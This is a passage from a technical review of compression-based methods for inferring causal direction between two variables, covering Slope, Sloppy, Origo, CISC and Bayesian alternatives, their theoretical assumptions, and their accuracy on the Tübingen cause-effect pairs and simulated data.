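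1. The effect is a function of the cause plus noise, and α sets the level of the noise.
2. The noise has mean zero and unit variance before this scaling.
3. The cause and the noise have bounded ranges, so both variables can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. The best function for predicting the cause from the effect has at least as many parameters as the best function for predicting the effect from the cause.

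Under these assumptions, the theorem is meant to show that the causal direction has the lower score as the noise goes to zero, with a tie only for linear functions. The proof uses Blöbaum and colleagues' result that the causal direction has the smaller error, and assumption 4, which gives it fewer parameters. Since γ and λ are increasing, the sum must be smaller too.

The printed theorem inverts its ratio. It divides the causal score by the anti-causal one and concludes that the result is at least 1, which would make the causal score the larger. Blöbaum and colleagues divide the anti-causal error by the causal one, and Marx and Vreeken give the correct inequality earlier in their paper. The mistake does not affect the algorithm, which picks the lower score, but Marx repeats it in the thesis.

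More importantly, the theorem needs a fifth assumption, that the slope is uncorrelated with w. The two-slope curve with 90% of its weight on the steep half meets the other four if the functions in the two directions have the same number of parameters, yet its error is smaller in the wrong direction.

The causal direction remains undecidable for linear functions because their slope is constant and the inverse of a straight line is also a straight line with as many parameters. If both variables are standardised to unit variance, the error is 1 − ρ² in both directions, whatever the noise level. The theorem doesn't cover Slope's own score because its penalty depends on the values of the parameters as well as their number. It would cover a score with a fixed penalty per parameter. Such a penalty can be too high or too low as a measure of description length, which is how Sloppy got its name.

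Sloppy's score has no term for P(X) or P(Y). Marx and Vreeken justify this by arguing that rescaling gives X and Y about the same Kolmogorov complexity. But two variables with the same range can have distributions of very different shapes. Marx is more careful in his thesis, where he writes that the approach essentially ignores these complexities or assumes they are equal.

### Is the causal function simpler?

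Marx and Vreeken say they cannot show that assumption 4 holds in general, but they see strong indications that it often does. A low-degree polynomial has no inverse with fewer parameters. General polynomial equations above degree four have no solution in terms of roots, and x + sin x has no elementary inverse. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but almost impossible to reverse.

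These examples show that some functions are simpler than their inverses, but not that the simpler function always runs from cause to effect. If we drop a ball from height h, the height determines the time it takes to fall, t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The inverse, h = gt²/2, is a single quadratic term. One version of Sloppy builds its curves from polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and reciprocals, so it can represent the inverse exactly but needs several terms to approximate the causal function. The number of parameters depends on the chosen building blocks, so whether assumption 4 holds depends partly on which ones the software uses.

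With plain AIC or BIC, a few extra parameters would seldom outweigh a clear difference in errors. Marx and Vreeken, however, replace log(error) with log(error + 1), because the logarithm is undefined at 0 and negative for errors between 0 and 1. Choosing the lower of two scores does not require positive numbers, but the theorem's ratio and Sloppy's confidence measure do. Adding 1 greatly shrinks the difference between small errors. With 1,000 points, squared errors of 0.0100 and 0.0121 differ by 275 without the 1 and by 3 with it, while each extra parameter adds about 10 to the BIC score. (These errors correspond to the earlier spreads of 0.10 and 0.11. The difference of 275 is twice Slope's 138 bits because AIC and BIC use a doubled scale.) As the noise goes to zero, both modified logarithms also go to zero, and only the penalties separate the two directions. The score therefore loses the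 asymmetry in the errors in the same limit for which Blöbaum and colleagues proved it.

In the falling-ball example, if the heights are spread evenly and both variables run from 0 to 1, a straight line fits the square-root curve with a mean squared error of 0.0022. Even a perfect fit would improve the modified score by only 3.2, so BIC would still select the line. AIC, with a penalty of 2 per parameter, would favor adding a quadratic term.

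Marx and Vreeken rescaled the real pairs to run from 0 to 1. They report that BIC mostly chose linear functions for these pairs, and that they used AIC instead. The published formula could lead BIC to choose linear functions, but whether it did depends on what the software computes. BIC's heavier penalty may be enough to explain the result.

### How Sloppy did on synthetic data

Marx and Vreeken tested nine collections of 100 simulated pairs, with 1,000 points per pair. They standardised the variables and used BIC with cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces. Sloppy got every pair right in the two collections with additive noise, one using general nonlinear functions and the other sigmoidal (S-shaped) functions. It did worse on the random smooth curves from Mooij and colleagues, which Marx and Vreeken attribute to pairs with nearly linear functions, high noise or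 mixed distributions.

The penalty appears to keep the splines simple and improve accuracy. In a test without it, on data rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the splines used more than 140 degrees of freedom on average, compared with 5 for Sloppy. Average accuracy over the nine collections and the Tübingen pairs fell from 81% to 60%. The rescaling of the simulated data also changed, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

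Sloppy did poorly on only one collection, in which the function is sigmoidal and the noise level varies with the cause, Y = f(X) + g(X) · N. Marx and Vreeken point out that such data violate their model. That cannot fully explain the result, because Sloppy got every pair right in another collection with the same form of noise but different nonlinear functions. *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Presence of Heteroscedastic Noise* (Xu, Mian and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate method that Vreeken's group later developed for this kind of noise.

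## How often are the methods right, and what limits them?

Scoring a method requires knowing the true causal direction. In simulated data, the program that generates the data sets the direction, but for real measurements someone has to decide which variable is the cause. Most scores on real data come from one collection, the *Tübingen pairs*.

### The Tübingen pairs

Joris Mooij and colleagues described the collection in a 2016 survey of methods. According to *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), it has 108 data sets from fields such as biology, climate science, economics and sociology. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) notes that in six of them, the cause or the effect consists of several variables. That leaves 102 for methods that compare two single variables. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through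 the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes the collection as the only real-world data set that the field widely accepts.

The true directions are based on expert knowledge. That is good enough for altitude and temperature, but sometimes the right direction depends on how one interprets the columns. In a separate case study, Budhathoki and Vreeken ran Origo on records of 120 potential patients and were satisfied when it inferred that two diseases cause the symptoms. But the disease columns contain presumptive diagnoses. If a doctor made these from the symptoms, one could argue that the symptoms cause the diagnoses.

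The collection also contains only pairs whose causal direction people believe they know. Researchers would want to use the methods on pairs whose direction nobody knows, and these may be harder.

Some pairs come from the same source data. If seven pairs come from one survey and a method happens to suit that survey, the method gets credit seven times in a plain count. Each pair in the collection therefore has a weight, and related pairs have smaller weights.

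### The published scores

| Method | Pairs | Preparation | All pairs | Most confident pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origo | 95 | values sorted into bins | 58% | 70% right in the top 21% |
| CISC | 95 | each distinct value a category | 67% | all right in the top 21 pairs |
| Slope | 98 | rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 81.7%, weighted | all right in the top 34 pairs |
| Sloppy | 99 | rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | plotted without a number | one error in the top 31% |

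Origo's score of 58% on 95 pairs is within the range expected from chance, since tossing a coin for each pair would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. On the fifth of pairs where it was most confident, Origo got about 14 out of 20 right, and coin tossing would do at least as well 6% of the time. Budhathoki and Vreeken also tried several ways of binning the data and reported the one with the best results. On six data sets with several variables on at least one side, Origo got four right and one wrong, and made no decision on the sixth.

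CISC did better than chance, and 21 correct answers in a row would be very unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent. Budhathoki and Vreeken did not bin the data for this test, because no known way of binning provably preserves the causal direction. But CISC's decision depends heavily on how many distinct values each variable has and how often each value occurs. Recording a length to the nearest centimetre instead of the nearest millimetre would change these counts without changing the causal direction. CISC may therefore have scored well only because the counts are related to the causal direction in this collection.

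Slope appeared to beat its rivals by a wide margin. Marx and Vreeken ran four other methods on the same test and got scores between 56% and 71%, the highest from Resit, which uses additive noise models. Slope was also more accurate when it was more confident. The stricter threshold from the previous section (C above 0.00864) removed 32 pairs, 17 of which Slope had gotten wrong, and raised its weighted accuracy on the rest to 95.2%.

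They also tried Slope on ten pairs from a study of 82 semiconductor materials. The effect in every pair is the energy difference between two crystal structures, and the cause is one of ten physical properties. Slope got nine right and Resit four. The ten tests are not independent because the pairs share one effect, so anything that makes the energy difference look like an effect after rescaling would help with all of them.

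Marx and Vreeken plot Sloppy's overall accuracy on the Tübingen pairs but don't give the number. The 81% average mentioned earlier comes mostly from simulated data. They say the Tübingen pairs are the only data set on which Slope beats Sloppy. *FoundCause* (2026), which introduces a pretrained neural network for causal discovery, reports a weighted accuracy of 69.8% for Sloppy on 102 pairs.

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable because they cover different versions of the collection, only the last two use its weights, and the data preparation differs. *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (2025) also leaves out nine pairs as too discrete for methods that assume continuous data, and warns that leaving them out may lower the scores it reports for older methods.

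Researchers also made some choices after looking at the benchmark, such as switching Sloppy from BIC to AIC. Marx and Vreeken had a reason other than accuracy, since BIC mostly selected straight lines, for which the theorem leaves the direction undecided. Still, they used the same pairs to help set up the method and to test it.

### What decides Slope's real pairs?

Slope chose linear functions 54.6% of the time, exponential ones 23.7% and cubic ones 15.5%. When Marx and Vreeken allowed only linear functions, which makes Slope mainly compare variances, accuracy dropped by just a few percentage points. So the curvature argument behind Sloppy's theorem cannot explain most of Slope's success.

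Local functions, the extra curves that Slope fits where a value repeats, contribute more. Without them, accuracy fell to about 73%. That figure comes from a plot of only the statistically significant decisions, on which full Slope scores 85.2%, so the loss may be 12 points rather than the 9 suggested by comparison with 81.7%. Part of the gain from local functions may arise because Slope leaves out the ordering bits, and this omission favours the variable with more repeated values as the cause.

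An experiment in *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) fits this explanation. Stienstra, who had an AI coding agent carry out the work, generated pairs of categorical variables and gave each category a number. Slope got every pair right when one cause value could lead to several effect values, and every pair wrong when several cause values led to the same effect value. It apparently took the variable with fewer values as the cause each time.

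A variable's resolution alone is a poor guide to causal direction on the real pairs, so we can't conclude that Slope succeeds there merely because people record causes more coarsely than effects. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* tests Slope's term for the supposed cause on its own. This term depends only on the number of rows and the variable's resolution. On the Tübingen pairs, its area under the ROC curve is 53.7%, compared with 80.5% for full Slope and 50% for guessing. Resolution may matter more in combination with the local functions.

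### Independent re-tests

Stienstra ran Slope's published code on 100 Tübingen pairs and obtained a weighted accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 82.4% in the 2017 paper on Slope. Stienstra attributes most of the difference to two pairs for which Slope gave no decision. These were counted as errors, and leaving them out raises the accuracy to 81.7%.

These two figures imply that the two pairs carry about 5.5% of the total weight. Under Marx and Vreeken's stated rule, which counts an undecided pair as half right, the score would be about 80%. Their journal paper covers 98 pairs, so the two pairs could have been added to the file later rather than left undecided by Slope. Either way, a single heavily weighted pair can move the score by almost three points.

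For comparison, Stienstra built a method around bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. The method rounds each variable to 256 levels, sorts the values of one variable by the other, and compresses the differences between neighbouring values. If Y depends smoothly on X, sorting by X should make these differences small and easy to compress. The method compares how much sorting by each variable shortens the other, relative to the other's unsorted length, and takes the variable that gives the larger reduction as the cause.

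On the same 100 pairs, this method had a weighted score of 76.0%. Slope got 73 right and the compressor got 67, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). On a slightly larger set of 102 pairs, the compressor scored 74.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.2% to 84.7%. Slope's score must be roughly as uncertain, because its test set was about the same size.

Slope does worse on simulated data. Stienstra tested it on the three sets of random smooth curves from Mooij and colleagues, on which it had already done poorly in Marx and Vreeken's tests. Slope got 45, 46 and 47 of 100 pairs right. Sloper got 57, 60 and 81, but only 71.1% on the Tübingen pairs. So Slope, the version that does best on real data, does no better than guessing on data with a known mechanism outside its function class.

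Rescaling and rounding also affect other methods. IGCI, which compares entropies, scored 66.1% when Stienstra rescaled the variables to a fixed range and 54.5% with a Gaussian reference. Replacing the measurements with their ranks, which flattens both distributions, lowered the bzip2 method's score by 16 points. That method also failed a test that Stienstra had specified in advance. With an invertible function and no noise, it should have favoured neither direction, but it was right 78% of the time for one S-shaped function and never for a cubic. Stienstra attributes this to the interaction between the 256 levels and the curvature of the function. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* reports that Mooij and colleagues had also blamed discretisation for large swings in the accuracy of entropy-based scores.

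### Hidden common causes

All these tests assume that one of the two variables causes the other. Stienstra also simulated 500 pairs with a direct causal link and 500 in which a hidden variable caused both. Slope's median confidence was higher for the confounded pairs (0.0145) than for the direct ones (0.0088), so high confidence does not rule out a hidden common cause. If this measure is the same C as before, more than half of the confounded pairs would pass Marx and Vreeken's significance threshold.

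One way to handle a hidden common cause is to include it in the comparison. Budhathoki and Vreeken suggested in their paper on CISC that if a hidden variable Z causes both X and Y, a description that includes Z should be shorter than a description in either direction. David Kaltenpoth and Vreeken took up the problem in *We Are Not Your Real Parents* (2019). According to Marx and Vreeken, the paper's method adapts the two-part approach to tell whether two variables are causally related or probably confounded. This relaxes the assumption of causal sufficiency, but the result now depends on a model of a variable that nobody has measured.

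### Does the postulate justify a two-part code?

Another problem is that the postulate compares distributions, whereas the two-part codes used in practice also describe the data. In *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, Marx and Vreeken point out that simply including the data can remove the asymmetry between the two directions, because symmetry of information makes complete descriptions of the data equally long in both.

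They therefore study an ideal two-part code, with x and y as the observed data:

K(P(X)) + K(x | P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + K(y | x, P(Y | X)).

By a known theorem, the average of K(x | P(X)) over data from P(X) equals the entropy H(X), up to a constant. The average of the last term is likewise H(Y | X). The two entropies add up to the joint entropy, so the average total is

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + H(X, Y).

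The same steps give K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)) + H(X, Y) for the other direction. The joint entropy cancels, leaving the original inequality between the distributions, so on average the ideal two-part code and the postulate favour the same direction.

The proof requires finitely many outcomes, rational probabilities and distributions of finite complexity. It also uses the true distributions and the shortest possible programs. A practical method instead uses a sample, a chosen class of models and a particular way of encoding them.

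Slope also differs from the ideal code, in which the data take the same number of bits on average in both directions and only the descriptions of the distributions differ in length. Slope's result usually depends on the bits needed to encode the errors, and the bits for the functions matter little. Slope can still be right if its functions and Gaussian noise fit the true mechanism better than the reverse. Marx and Vreeken expect it to be reliable when its function class contains the true function and it can model the noise. But this is an assumption about the form of the mechanism, much like the one behind additive noise models, and it does not follow from the theorem.

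Marx and Vreeken also warn that describing model and data jointly can remove the asymmetry between the two causal directions. If X causes Y, the data for Y may contain information about P(X | Y). A code that describes P(X | Y) after those data can use this information, which shortens the description in the wrong direction. The code for the mechanism must therefore not use the data for the supposed cause.

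*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* criticises how these methods encode the cause. Slope treats every variable as uniform, and its competitors make similarly rigid assumptions, so none of them captures the actual shape of P(X). As evidence, the paper shows that their terms for the cause do little better than guessing when used alone, with areas under the ROC curve between 49.0% and 55.6% for four methods. It proposes measuring how many bits it takes to reproduce X to a limited accuracy that depends on the sample. This restores a part of the postulate that Slope and Sloppy effectively drop.

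### A Bayesian alternative

In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2024), Dhir, Power and van der Wilk object that Sloppy's parameter count depends on how one writes the function, and that counting parameters works even less well for models with very many parameters or no fixed number of them. They replace the penalty with prior probabilities.

For X→Y, they place independent priors on P(X) and P(Y | X), which expresses the independence of cause and mechanism. They then compute the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the distributions that the priors allow. They do the same for Y→X and choose the direction with the higher marginal likelihood.

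This can work even when the models for both directions can fit any joint distribution, so their best fits tie. Janzing and Schölkopf's example of a coin that causes a mixture of two normal distributions shows why. In the reverse direction, the S-shaped curve has to match the two humps. Independent priors for the curve and the humps put most of their probability on combinations that don't match, which lowers the average. Dhir and colleagues prove that the two marginal likelihoods can agree on all data sets only if independent priors in one direction stay independent when translated into the other.

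Their method gives up the guarantee of finding the right direction with unlimited data. If P and Q are the distributions over data sets that the two causal models predict, the probability of error is

½ · (1 − TV(P, Q)),

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. When Dhir and colleagues drew 100 data sets from their own model, they estimated an error close to zero. For real data, the estimate is only as good as the priors, and they derive a bound on how far it can be off.

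Their method reached an area under the ROC curve of 78.3% on the Tübingen pairs. Sloppy reached 65.3% when they re-ran it, and the best of the other competitors, a neural network method, reached 76.6%. They chose a flexible model based on Gaussian processes, which lets the noise change shape and size with the cause.

The Bayesian approach is related to compression because the negative logarithm of a marginal likelihood is a code length. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) uses this connection in a method called COMIC. Its identifiability result relies on marginal likelihoods and does not require the postulates about Kolmogorov complexity.

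### Later methods on the same pairs

Vreeken's group also dealt with noise that varies with the cause, which had defeated Sloppy on one of the simulated collections. The 2022 method by Xu, Mian, Marx and Vreeken, HECI, divides the range of the supposed cause into segments and allows each segment its own noise level. On the real pairs, this has not produced a clear gain over Sloppy, as the results in *FoundCause* show:

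| Method | Weighted accuracy | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | 69.8% | 60.3% |
| HECI | 68.9% | 60.3% |
| FoundCause | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| RECI | 63.7% | 58.8% |

All four rows use the same 102 pairs, and undecided or failed pairs count as half right. HECI failed on three pairs that contain a binary variable.

The ranking depends on how the pairs are weighted. Sloppy has the best weighted score, but its unweighted score is barely above the range expected from coin flips. The neural network gets far more pairs right, and many of the extra ones are presumably related pairs that carry little weight. RECI scored 70.7% in Stienstra's test and 63.7% here, a larger difference than the gaps between the top three weighted scores.

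Compared with these results, Slope's 81.7% was high for its time, and neither re-test reports a higher weighted score. But in the later tests Slope scored in the high seventies and Sloppy around 70%, both with wide margins of error. A simple file compressor also comes close to Slope.

Researchers still use compression to infer causal direction. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) fits cubic splines and, assuming a uniform prior for both variables, compares only the code lengths of the effect given the cause. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) is theoretical and replaces Kolmogorov complexity with an upper bound for a restricted class of programs. Mian, Marx and Vreeken extended the principle beyond pairs of variables in *Discovering Fully Oriented Causal Networks* (2021), which uses a two-part code to search for the complete causal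 graph, including the directions that independence tests leave undetermined.
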